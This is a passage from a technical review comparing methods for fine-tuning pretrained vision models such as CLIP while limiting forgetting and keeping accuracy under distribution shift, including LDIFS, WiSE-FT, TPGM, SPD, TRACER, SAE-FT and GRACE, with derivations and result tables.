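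Φ(xᵢ; w_B) ≈ Φ(xᵢ; w_B⁰) + Jᵢδ

Putting this into the LDIFS penalty gives

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖Jᵢδ‖² = δᵀGδ, where G = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ

Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues derive this formula for a related setting in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026). They fine-tune a network separately on several tasks and then add up the weight changes. To stop one task's weight change from disrupting another task, they penalise how much it alters the last-layer activations on the other task's data. Neither they nor Mukhoti and colleagues apply the formula to LDIFS, but the same algebra holds for the normalised features that LDIFS takes from five depths.

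The penalties discussed so far then differ only in the matrix between δᵀ and δ:

| Penalty | Matrix | Images needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Identity | None |
| L2-SP-Fisher | Diagonal of the Fisher information | Source images |
| LDIFS, for small changes | G, the average of JᵢᵀJᵢ | Fine-tuning images |

G has a row and a column for every weight, so for ViT-B/32 it would have nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ entries. Porrello and colleagues need G because they want to share it in place of private data, so they approximate it with small blocks for each layer. LDIFS doesn't need to compute G, because it measures the feature change directly by running both networks on the same images. This measurement also remains correct for large weight changes, where the linear formula fails.

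Suppose moving the weights by one unit in one direction changes the features of the fine-tuning images by 2, and moving them by one unit in another changes those features by 0.1. The LDIFS penalties are 4λ and 0.01λ, whereas the L2-SP penalty (without its factor of ½) is λ for both. If the second direction has a large effect on the features of traffic signs, a network fine-tuned on satellite images could lose those features with almost no increase in the LDIFS penalty. Penalising feature changes on the fine-tuning data therefore allows harmless changes to the weights, but also allows changes that are harmful only on other data.

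In the extreme case, moving the weights along δ doesn't change the features of any fine-tuning image, so Jᵢδ = 0 for every i and the penalty is zero. Plain gradient descent doesn't move the weights in such a direction anyway, as in the two-layer linear model, provided that Φ includes the features that the head uses.

In that model's two-dimensional example, the only training input is (1, 0), so a penalty on the raw feature constrains b₁ but not b₂. Given enough training, training with this penalty reaches the same correct solution as L2-SP without decay on the head. If weight decay is added to the backbone, it gradually shrinks b₂ to zero under the feature penalty, whereas L2-SP pulls b₂ back towards 0.707.

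The LDIFS experiments did use weight decay, set to 0.1 in AdamW. At their learning rate of 0.00001, each step removes at most a millionth of a weight. Over the roughly 1,850 steps on EuroSAT, an unprotected weight would shrink by less than 0.2%, which is negligible. Over the 100,000 steps on ImageNet, it would shrink by about 5%. Other departures from the linear picture may matter more in practice. Adam rescales the gradients, which can turn an update towards unprotected directions. The Jacobians also change during training, so a direction that doesn't affect the fine-tuning images at the start may affect them later.

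### From matching outputs to matching features

LDIFS is a form of distillation, which trains one network to reproduce what another computes. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used distillation to add a task to a network without keeping the old task's data. Before training, they run the new images through the old network and record the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. They then train a head for the new classes and penalise changes in the old head's probabilities for the same images. If an ImageNet network is trained to classify birds, for example, each bird photograph is used both to learn the species and to preserve the network's ImageNet predictions for that photograph.

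The penalty is a cross-entropy between the recorded and current probabilities after both have been softened:

softened pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the less likely classes count for more. Their probabilities carry information about which classes the old network treats as similar. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) applies the method, with the same temperature, to networks that learn a series of tasks.

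Output matching uses fewer resources than LDIFS because 1,000 probabilities per image are easier to store than 192,000 activations. But output matching needs a fixed list of old classes, and CLIP can classify against any list of names. Matching features avoids having to choose which set of outputs to preserve.

Li and Hoiem also compared output matching with a squared penalty on weight changes, the same penalty that L2-SP places on the backbone. Output matching gave a better combination of accuracy on the old and new tasks, on two pairs of tasks and over a range of strengths. Their explanation is that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs.

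Their experiments also include an early test of training the new head alone before the whole network, as LP-FT does. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet network on birds without any penalty, training the head first raised final ImageNet accuracy from 42.5% to 50.9%, against 57.0% for the original network, but lowered accuracy on birds from 59.8% to 57.0%. With the output-matching penalty, ImageNet accuracy was 54.7% when the head was trained first and 53.5% when it wasn't. The penalty alone therefore prevented most of the forgetting, and training the head first helped much less when the penalty was used.

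Less-forgetting learning moved the penalty from the outputs to the last layer of features. In *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016) freeze the old head and train the backbone on new data, penalising half the squared distance between old and new features. The method requires the old and new tasks to have the same classes. They trained a network on handwritten digits and then on photographed house numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.3% to 59.9%. With a fairly strong penalty, accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.4%, while accuracy on house numbers was 83.8%, compared with 87.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The last-layer version of LDIFS closely resembles this method, except that it trains the head and normalises the features.

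DELTA, by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, compares feature maps, which are the grids of activations that a convolutional network's filters produce. Its penalty for one image is

Σⱼ Wⱼ ‖FMⱼ(new) − FMⱼ(old)‖²

where FMⱼ is the map from filter j. To set the weight Wⱼ, they first train a head for the target task on the frozen network. They then switch off one filter at a time and measure how much the loss on that image rises. Filters that already help with the target task get large weights, and the others are free to change.

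Li, Xiong and colleagues tested DELTA only for target accuracy. With a ResNet-101, they found:

| Target dataset | L2-SP | Feature maps, equal weights | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 85.1 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Dogs | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 85.4 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 87.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Birds | 79.5 | 78.9 | 80.5 |
| Food | 86.4 | 85.9 | 86.3 |

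With equal weighting, penalising change in features did no better on average than penalising change in weights with L2-SP. The gain in target accuracy here came from choosing which features to preserve. After training on dogs, about 90% of the filters had moved further from their pretrained weights under DELTA than under L2-SP, and a few had moved very far. Li, Xiong and colleagues interpret this as the network reusing filters that the target task did not need.

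Such reuse is desirable if only the target task matters, but a filter that is useless for recognising dogs may be essential for recognising traffic signs. DELTA could well forget more than an equally weighted penalty would. LDIFS gives every depth the same weight and does not use the target labels to decide what to preserve, which suits its aim of limiting forgetting.

### What the penalty takes for granted

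A feature penalty can preserve an ability only if the fine-tuning images exercise it. Li and Hoiem tested this assumption for output matching by adding new tasks to a network trained on ImageNet. One task was recognising handwritten digits, where they expected output matching to fail. The table shows how many percentage points of ImageNet accuracy the network lost with each method, from a starting accuracy of about 57%. All three methods trained the new head first.

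| New task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Less-forgetting learning | Learning without Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Indoor scenes | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Birds | 6.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.1 | 10.2 | 7.3 |

On everyday objects, matching either outputs or features halved the loss. On digits, matching the last layer's features did not help, presumably because black-and-white digits activate few of the features that distinguish ImageNet's classes. LDIFS did better on the same digits. When Mukhoti and colleagues used it to fine-tune CLIP, average probe accuracy on other datasets rose slightly. Part of the difference may come from how accuracy was measured, since probing retrains the head and the ImageNet evaluation doesn't. CLIP's broader pretraining and LDIFS's use of earlier layers may also have contributed, so the result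 does not show that feature matching works with any fine-tuning set.

Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, argue that small or uniform fine-tuning sets preserve only a limited range of concepts. They also question penalising squared distance between features, because they say matching every image's features point by point is too strict and ignores which images lie near each other in feature space. They found that forgetting correlated more strongly with a measure that compares whole distributions of features than with squared distance. Their objection is strongest for someone who will train a new head, since that head can undo a rotation of the features. For someone who keeps the zero-shot head, the features' exact positions matter, so strict matching is easier to justify.

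LDIFS also assumes that the old features are worth keeping. To do well on house numbers, where linear probing did poorly, the network has to change its features considerably, and the penalty opposes useful changes as much as harmful ones. The balance between learning the new task and keeping the old features depends on λ, which Mukhoti and colleagues chose by validation accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks.

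The same applies to faults in the pretrained network. If it recognises an object partly from the background, or associates a group of people with a stereotype, LDIFS preserves the features behind that behaviour. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that biases can carry over into the fine-tuned model, and leave open the question of how to remove them while keeping the other features.

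## Later methods that change when, where and how firmly the network is anchored

L2-SP and LDIFS apply one penalty strength to the whole backbone throughout training. Among later methods, WiSE-FT leaves training unchanged and moves the weights back toward their pretrained values afterwards, three methods from one research group constrain some layers more than others, and TRACER lets the anchor move. For most of these methods, the evidence comes from comparisons that their own developers ran. WiSE-FT is the main exception, because other groups have tested it against their own methods.

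### Averaging the weights after training

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It starts from CLIP with its zero-shot head, fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, and then averages each weight with its pretrained value:

w = (1 − α)w⁰ + αw¹

Here w⁰ stands for the pretrained weights and w¹ for the fine-tuned ones, both including the head. Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Trying another value requires no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

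They fine-tuned the largest CLIP model on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted versions:

| Model | Target accuracy | Shifted accuracy, mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Head trained, backbone frozen | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| The same, averaged at α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| The same, averaged at α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models produces a model that outperforms each of them on both measures. On shifted data, averaging all the weights gains 3.5 points over the zero-shot model and averaging only the head gains 2.5, so most of the improvement needs no change to the features.

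When only the head differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, which makes the gain easier to explain. If the two models predict different classes for an image, the averaged prediction usually matches that of the more confident model. The fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot head was more confident on most of the shifted sets, so the averaged prediction tended to follow whichever head was more accurate.

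Averaging all the layers is riskier. As α goes from 0 to 1, the weights follow a straight line from w⁰ to w¹, and the midpoint is a network that training never produced. If the loss is high there, the averaged network performs badly even when both endpoints perform well. The two hidden units compared earlier, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with 20 and 0.3, both turn a positive input x into 6x. Their average has weights 11 and 1.65 and turns x into about 18x. For two networks trained from different random weights, the midpoint typically classifies no better than chance.

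Fine-tuning usually avoids this because training for w¹ started from w⁰. If the change δ = w¹ − w⁰ is small enough, the outputs change almost linearly along the line between them, so going halfway in the weights gives roughly the average of the two models' outputs. On ImageNet and its five shifts, Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy at every α was at least as high as a straight line between the two models' accuracies. They leave open why the loss has this shape.

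The linear picture is only part of the explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compared features using a similarity score that is 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way. After ordinary fine-tuning, the features' similarity to the pretrained ones was 0.40. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned features raised it to 0.67, while averaging the weights raised it to 0.83. These two averages would give the same score if the features changed linearly with the weights.

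The method also needs a working pretrained head. In the earlier two-dimensional example, full fine-tuning starts with a head of 0 and ends with a head of 0.884 and a first feature entry of 1.132. Halfway between start and end, the prediction for the training input is 0.41 instead of 1, because averaging has halved the head. For backbones without a zero-shot head, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) avoids this problem by averaging a linear-probed model with the LP-FT model fine-tuned from it, so both models have a trained head.

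WiSE-FT moves the fine-tuned weights back toward their old values by the same fraction in every direction, while L2-SP holds them back more where the task loss is flat. In the quadratic approximation used for L2-SP, with an old weight of 2 and a task optimum of 3, L2-SP ended at 2.80 in the steep direction and 2.09 in the nearly flat one. If fine-tuning has reached the optimum, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 ends at 2.5 in both, so it gives up more of the fit where the loss is steep. Yet when Wortsman and colleagues tried penalizing distance from the zero-shot weights, no penalty strength matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of accuracy on the target distribution and under distribution shift.

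They also found that it reduces the damage from a poor learning rate. With ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under distribution shift differed by up to 8 points, a gap that could not have been detected with ImageNet validation data.

Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, confirmed the gain on shifted data with a smaller CLIP transformer, but not the gain on target data. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally raised mean accuracy on three shifted ImageNet tests from 40.6% to 50.7%, but lowered target accuracy from 84.2% to 82.1%. With a CLIP ResNet-50 on DomainNet, accuracy fell sharply between the two sets of weights. A working zero-shot head therefore doesn't guarantee that averaging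 will help, and accuracy along the path between the weights is worth checking for each new backbone.

### A distance limit for each layer

The method that Tian and colleagues were testing against WiSE-FT, known as TPGM, gives each layer its own limit γ on how far it may move from its pretrained weights. After a training step, it projects the layer back inside the limit:

w ← w⁰ + min(1, γ/‖w − w⁰‖)(w − w⁰)

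If a layer has moved 0.5 from its pretrained weights and its limit is 0.2, the projection keeps 40% of the movement. It doesn't change a layer that has moved only 0.1. L2-SP instead pulls every layer toward its pretrained weights, however far the layer has moved.

The difficulty is choosing the limits. The smaller CLIP transformer has 154 separate groups of weights and biases, and even two options for each would give more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. TPGM learns the limits instead:

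1. Take an ordinary training step.
2. Hold the weights fixed, project them with the current limits and measure the loss on held-out target images. Adjust the limits by gradient descent to reduce that loss.
3. Project the weights with the new limits.

Held-out images matter because a looser limit nearly always improves the network's fit to its training images. The method never uses shifted data, so it assumes that what helps on new target images also helps on shifted ones.

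For ImageNet, Tian and colleagues carried out the second and third steps only once, after fine-tuning. In this form, TPGM is WiSE-FT with a separate, learned α for each layer, and it needs the same low-loss path. It kept target accuracy at 84.2% and raised shifted accuracy from 40.6% to 48.6%. When they tightened the limits until target accuracy was close to that of WiSE-FT, TPGM reached 82.4% on target data and 51.4% on shifted data, compared with 82.1% and 50.7% for WiSE-FT. Choosing a limit for each layer therefore improved on a single α by less than a point. TPGM may be more useful in practice for finding a setting that doesn't reduce target accuracy.

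The CLIP ResNet-50 needed projection at every step, which increased training time from about 29 hours to 34. After training on DomainNet's photographs, TPGM scored 83.6% on target data and 39.7% on four other image styles. Full fine-tuning scored 80.9% and 34.2%, and L2-SP scored 82.1% and 38.3%. With a tenth of the training data, TPGM led full fine-tuning by much more, scoring 73.2% and 30.4% against 57.4% and 19.1%. But training only the batch-normalisation layers and the head scored 71.0% and 30.0%, so simply freezing the other layers achieved most of this gain.

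TPGM consistently set the tightest limits on the layers near the input. This agrees with Plested and colleagues' finding that applying L2-SP only to the lower layers avoided some of its performance losses.

Tian and colleagues explain the benefit with a single-layer linear model whose true weights are w⋆. If the projection keeps a fraction α of the movement, then

expected error ≤ (1 − α)ετ + (ε + α‖w¹ − w⁰‖)τ⊥

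where ε is the distance between w⁰ and w⋆, and τ and τ⊥ are the average sizes of the parts of a test input inside and outside the span of the training data. The first term favours a large α, so that the model can learn the task, and the second favours a small one. Good pretrained weights have a small ε and so call for a tight limit.

This argument depends on the optimiser. In a single-layer model, plain gradient descent never changes the weights outside the span of the training data, so the term with α‖w¹ − w⁰‖ disappears from the error and projection can only do harm. The trade-off appears with optimisers such as Adam, which can move the weights out of the span.

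Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, make the learning of limits cheaper. Their method, FTP, uses no separate held-out batch. Each training step already computes a gradient g on a new batch, at weights that the previous step projected. If u is the direction in which the layer had moved away from its pretrained weights before that projection, then

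change in loss per unit of extra limit = g·u

FTP loosens the limit when the value is negative, because the loss would fall if the layer could move further, and tightens it when the value is positive. The calculation reuses a gradient that training already computes, and FTP runs on average 35% faster than the earlier projection methods.

The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the limits change slowly, because FTP applies each new limit to the next set of weights instead of going back to correct the previous set. The second is that the new batch can substitute for held-out data. This is strictly true only in the first epoch, because after that the network has already trained on every image. To stop the limits becoming too tight for the network to learn the task, FTP takes any gradient that would shrink them and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0,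 the limits can only grow.

### Pulling a layer back only when the gradient agrees

In 2024, Tian and colleagues dropped the learned limits in favour of selective projection decay (SPD), which needs only a few extra lines in the optimiser. It is a version of L2-SP that acts on a layer only under a certain condition. For each layer, one step goes as follows:

1. Compute the displacement d = w − w⁰, meaning how far and in which direction the layer has moved so far, and the gradient g of the task loss on the current batch.
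2. Compute c = −g·d. The loss falls fastest in the direction −g. If c is positive, that direction points further away from the pretrained weights. If c is negative, it points back towards them.
3. Take the usual Adam step, which gives w̃.
4. If c is zero or positive, keep w̃. If c is negative, set

w ← w̃ − λr(w̃ − w⁰), with r = max(0, ‖w̃ − w⁰‖ − ‖d‖)/‖w̃ − w⁰‖

The ratio r is the share of the layer's total displacement that the latest step added. Take a layer with two weights and displacement d = (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5. If g = (−1, −1), then c = 0.7 and SPD does not change the step. If g = (1, 0.5), then c = −0.5, so moving the layer back towards its pretrained weights would reduce the loss. Suppose momentum still carries it outwards, to a displacement of (0.36, 0.48) and a distance of 0.6. Then r is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. With λ = 1, SPD returns the displacement to (0.3, 0.4). With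 λ = 2, SPD shrinks it to (0.24, 0.32), so the layer ends up closer to its pretrained weights than it was before the step.

The condition is based on how a stronger L2-SP penalty would have changed the loss on the next batch. The derivative of that loss with respect to λ is c times the learning rate. If c is negative, a stronger pull would have lowered the loss, and SPD applies the pull only then. The assumption is that a layer stops learning anything useful once its movement no longer reduces the loss.

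With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, SPD would do almost nothing, because whenever c is negative, the step brings the layer closer to w⁰ and r is zero. SPD mainly corrects movement that comes from momentum and from Adam's rescaling of the gradients. Tian and colleagues likewise argue that momentum and rescaling help a network explore when it starts from random weights but can move a pretrained one too far.

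The clearest comparison comes from their clip-art experiment, in which stronger L2-SP failed to improve shifted accuracy. With both models at a distance of 0.34 from the pretrained weights, SPD had 80.7% target accuracy and 45.3% shifted accuracy, compared with 78.9% and 41.1% for L2-SP. Tian and colleagues emphasise that shifted accuracy rose as SPD kept the network closer to its starting point (the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96). But these two models differed by 4 points in shifted accuracy at the same distance, so total distance cannot be the whole explanation, and which layers move also seems to matter.

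On ImageNet, with the smaller CLIP transformer, the same team reports:

| Method | Target accuracy | Shifted accuracy, mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.7 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 83.4 | 46.1 |
| FTP | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| SPD | 84.2 | 50.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 80.9 | 55.8 |
| WiSE-FT after SPD | 81.7 | 56.5 |

The means in the table are calculated from the individual test results. The paper gives a mean of 47.0 for full fine-tuning, which does not match its four test results and would make SPD's gain look about a point smaller.

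SPD improves on full fine-tuning without losing target accuracy, while WiSE-FT gains much more on shifted data but loses nearly 3 points on the target. The two methods also combine well. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) later tested SPD with a different CLIP backbone and found a weaker result: it beat full fine-tuning by only 0.6 points on shifted data and lost 1.2 points on target data. Two of SPD's three authors also worked on that paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

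### Keeping the pretraining loss instead of the weights

Goyal, Kumar and colleagues proposed FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain") in 2022. It has no anchor and instead keeps CLIP's pretraining loss, which ordinary fine-tuning replaces with cross-entropy over the classes. FLYP turns each label into a caption and trains the image and text networks together to match images with captions. The idea is that keeping the same loss will disturb the pretrained features less than switching to a new one would.

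Rival groups have tested FLYP with mixed results. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP transformer (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet. FLYP reached 60.6% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 57.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, with almost the same accuracy on the target data. With the coarser ViT-B/32, Chopra and colleagues found that FLYP gained only 0.3 points on shifted data and lost 2.7 on the target.

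They also checked for forgetting, using the zero-shot head on eight other datasets. Average accuracy was 59.3% before fine-tuning, 57.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 54.4% after FLYP. Accuracy at recognizing car models fell from 51.5% to 33.7% with FLYP. This is plausible because FLYP applies the pretraining loss to different data, with captions that name only ImageNet's classes. Developers often combine FLYP with WiSE-FT, which contributes most of the improvement, according to Tian and colleagues.

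### A teacher that follows the training path

TRACER also trains with CLIP's original loss, but adds an anchor. In distillation terms, the frozen copy that LDIFS uses is a fixed teacher, and the network being trained is the student. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues argue that a fixed teacher keeps the student from reaching the best solution for the task, and that the usual kind of moving teacher loses its influence as training goes on.

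Their theory replaces the image network with a single matrix W and freezes the text network. Fine-tuning then becomes a least-squares problem: make WX as close as possible to Y, where the columns of X are the training images and those of Y are targets computed from the captions. Let W⋆ be the smallest matrix that solves this problem. For an input direction inside the span of the training images, let h measure how much the images vary along it. Working through the formulas in the paper gives these final solutions:

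| Method | Directions inside the span | Directions outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | W⋆ | pretrained weights |
| L2-SP | h/(h + λ) of W⋆, the rest pretrained | pretrained weights |
| Fixed teacher | 1/(1 + λ) of W⋆, the rest pretrained | pretrained weights |
| TRACER's teacher | W⋆ | pretrained weights |

The third row shows the bias that Asadollahzadeh and colleagues object to. With λ = 1, a fixed teacher stops the student halfway to the task solution in every direction the task involves. They also describe L2-SP as an unstructured blend of old and new weights, but their own formula leaves the weights outside the span unchanged. L2-SP and a fixed teacher differ only inside the span, where L2-SP lets the weights move further from their pretrained values in directions along which the data vary more.

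The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The paper proves that, with TRACER's teacher, the student eventually reaches W⋆ inside the span and keeps the pretrained weights outside it, which is also where full fine-tuning ends. In the linear model, then, the moving teacher removes the bias by having no lasting effect on the solution. Any advantage over full fine-tuning has to come from stopping after a limited number of steps or from the nonlinearity of real networks.

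The usual moving teacher is an exponential moving average of the student's weights. At each step, its new weights are, say, 99% its old weights plus 1% the student's. As the student's weights change more slowly near the end of training, the teacher's weights get closer to them, and the pull toward the teacher fades.

TRACER averages all the student's weights since the start of training, giving more importance to the beginning and the end. If τ runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training, the weighting is

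κ(τ) = 1/(π√(τ(1 − τ)))

With this weighting, the first and last tenths of training each supply about 20% of the final teacher. The pretrained weights supply only about 0.3% in the ImageNet runs, which last about 25,000 steps. The teacher stays close to the pretrained network only to the extent that the student did early in training.

The distillation loss has four parts. One matches the student's features to the teacher's, another matches the similarities between the images and captions in a batch, and the other two compare the student's images with the teacher's captions and vice versa. In the experiments, the gap between the teacher's and student's predictions shrank steadily with an exponential average and stayed larger with TRACER's average.

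A small experiment measured forgetting in a network trained on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned on a new version of the task, in which colour nearly always indicated whether a digit was below 5. Full fine-tuning cut accuracy on the original digits by 37.8 points, from 96.8% to 59.0%. The drop was 13.6 points with L2-SP, 1.8 with a fixed teacher and 0.1 with a moving-average teacher. The fixed teacher therefore prevented nearly all the forgetting, leaving little room for the moving average to improve on it.

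On ImageNet, the paper treats a drop in shifted accuracy as a sign of forgetting and does not test unrelated tasks. The figures are for ViT-B/16 and average three runs:

| Method | Target accuracy | Shifted accuracy, mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Fixed teacher | 82.1 | 59.6 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 |

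Asadollahzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap of 5.9 points between a fixed teacher and TRACER to the moving anchor. CaRot is a closer comparison because it also combines CLIP's original loss with a moving teacher, an exponential average. TRACER scores 1.4 points higher than CaRot on shifted data and 0.4 lower on the target. With a larger transformer, the gain was 1.2 points on five shifted tests, and with a ResNet-50 there was almost none (42.73% against 42.71%). A moving teacher therefore seems to help, but the only evidence that TRACER's particular average is better than CaRot's is modest gains on transformers in its developers' own runs.

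An epoch takes about 22 minutes with TRACER, 16 with full fine-tuning and 29 with CaRot. TRACER is also easier to tune than CaRot in one respect, because its accuracy under distribution shift hardly changed whether the teacher was updated every step or every 2,500 steps.

### Letting existing features change but not new ones

LDIFS penalises all changes in its normalised features alike. Morelli and colleagues try to separate useful changes from harmful ones with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero entry gives the strength of one pattern, and many of these patterns match something a person can name, such as a ladder or red paint. We call these patterns concepts to distinguish them from the backbone's features.

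The autoencoder turns features r into a list s, keeping only the largest entries, and then reconstructs r as Ds, where D is a table with one direction in feature space for each concept. It trains on the pretrained features without using any labels and stays frozen during fine-tuning. If Δr and Δs are the changes in an image's features and concepts since pretraining, SAE-FT adds two penalties to the usual loss:

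λ₁‖Δr − DΔs‖² + λ₂(1/p) Σₖ |sₖ|

The second sum covers only concepts that were inactive for that image before fine-tuning, and p is the total number of concepts. The first penalty discourages feature changes that the concepts cannot express, and the second discourages new concepts from becoming active. The network can still strengthen or weaken concepts that were already active for that image. In one example, the pretrained model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. After SAE-FT, the schooner concept was still active but weaker, and the pirate-ship concept had become the strongest.

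This assumes that the pretrained network already has the concepts the task requires and that the autoencoder captured them. The autoencoder did not explain 22% of the variation in the pretrained features, and the first penalty discourages changes to the unexplained part whether or not they are useful.

With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, SAE-FT reached 82.9% target accuracy and averaged 64.6% on four distribution-shifted test sets. Morelli and colleagues took the figures for most rival methods from other papers, so differences in training could explain some of the gaps. Their comparison with a plain squared penalty on the change in the last layer's features is more informative. That penalty scored 82.8% and 64.5%, and the difference from SAE-FT is no larger than the variation between runs. They acknowledge that the gain over such penalties is marginal and present better control and interpretability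 as the main advantage.

SAE-FT did better than the plain penalty on animal photographs from camera traps, a task on which zero-shot CLIP performs badly. Its F1 score on shifted data, averaged over species, was 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the plain penalty, although SAE-FT's score varied by 1.6 between runs. The two methods tied on satellite images.

The plain penalty, which matches only the last layer, was enough to keep accuracy on shifted images about 5 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning. Mukhoti and colleagues found that matching only the last layer left much more forgetting than matching five depths, but they measured forgetting on other tasks rather than accuracy on the same task with different images, so the two findings are compatible. Morelli and colleagues also tested SAE-FT on other datasets, using the zero-shot head. After ImageNet training, average accuracy on four of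 them was 87.8%, compared with 86.7% before training and 83.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. All four contain everyday objects or animals, so they are a mild test of forgetting.

### Curvature and resistance to attacks

Chopra and colleagues also aim for accuracy on images altered by adversarial attacks. Their method, GRACE, keeps the weights close to their pretrained values and the curvature of the loss low. Adding random noise of variance σ² to every weight raises the loss on average by about σ²/2 times the sum of its curvatures, so a network in a flat region of the loss is less sensitive to small changes in its weights. They derive an upper bound on error that grows with three quantities, and GRACE has a component for each: distance from the pretrained weights, curvature, and the mismatch between features of different kinds of image.

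Low-rank adaptation keeps the weights near their pretrained values. To reduce curvature, each training step searches for a small change to the weights that raises the loss as much as possible, and then trains the network to perform well despite it. Layers with higher curvature get more complex perturbations. The last component compares three feature vectors for each image: the normal one, the one for an attacked copy of the image, and the one that the network computes with perturbed weights. GRACE penalises the volume of the box that these vectors span:

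penalty = √|det G|

where G is the 3 × 3 table of their dot products, with a tiny constant added to the diagonal.

This volume is near zero when all three vectors agree, but also whenever they lie in one plane. For example, if perturbing the weights leaves the features unchanged, the features of the attacked image can point in any direction and the penalty stays near zero. The penalty also does not use the pretrained features, since all three vectors come from the network being trained, so GRACE is anchored only through its low-rank weights.

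The results for ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning on ImageNet are:

| Model | Target accuracy | Shifted accuracy, mean of three tests | Eight other datasets, zero-shot head | Attacked ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.4 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 0.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.9 | 56.0 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.2 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 25.4 |

GRACE's large gain is on attacked images. The paper's headline out-of-distribution accuracy of 57.0% averages the second and third columns, which show opposite results. GRACE avoided the forgetting that full fine-tuning caused on other datasets, but it was less accurate than both full fine-tuning and CLIP itself on shifted ImageNet images. On unusually difficult natural photographs, which the paper counts separately, GRACE scored 20.0%, full fine-tuning 22.5% and zero-shot CLIP 32.7%.

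The paper's own measurements also give little reason to expect flatness to help with natural shifts. WiSE-FT had nearly the same peak curvature as full fine-tuning and slightly higher accuracy on shifted data. TeCoA, which trains on attacked images, had about half the curvature but only 37.2% accuracy on shifted data.

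## When each method keeps accuracy on shifted data

In the ten-shift experiment, LP-FT beat full fine-tuning by almost ten points on average, but in later comparisons its results range from gains of that size to small losses. Results for weight and feature penalties vary just as widely. Much of the variation depends on how well the pretrained features suit the task, how much the test data differ from the training data, the kind of model and the number of labelled examples.

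### The direct comparison on Living-17

Kumar and colleagues ran the clearest direct comparison of LP-FT with a weight penalty. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet images, on the animal photographs of Living-17.

| Method | Target accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.7 |
| L2-SP-style penalty | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| Learning rate ten times higher for the head | 97.2 | 80.4 |
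| Side-tuning | 95.5 | 81.0 |
| Linear probing | 96.5 | 82.2 |
| LP-FT | 97.8 | 82.6 |

Side-tuning freezes the pretrained network and adds the features of a second, trainable network to its output. Here the second network was another ResNet-50, initialized with random weights. Kumar and colleagues suspect that about 40,000 training images were too few for it to learn good features, which would explain the low target accuracy.

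The weight penalty closed about half of the gap between full fine-tuning and LP-FT in accuracy on the shifted images. Both the penalty and the faster head clearly beat full fine-tuning, and LP-FT clearly beat both. With three runs per setting, the confidence intervals are too wide to rank the penalty against the faster head, or LP-FT against linear probing. A network trained from scratch scored 58.2% on the shifted images, so even full fine-tuning keeps most of the benefit of pretraining.

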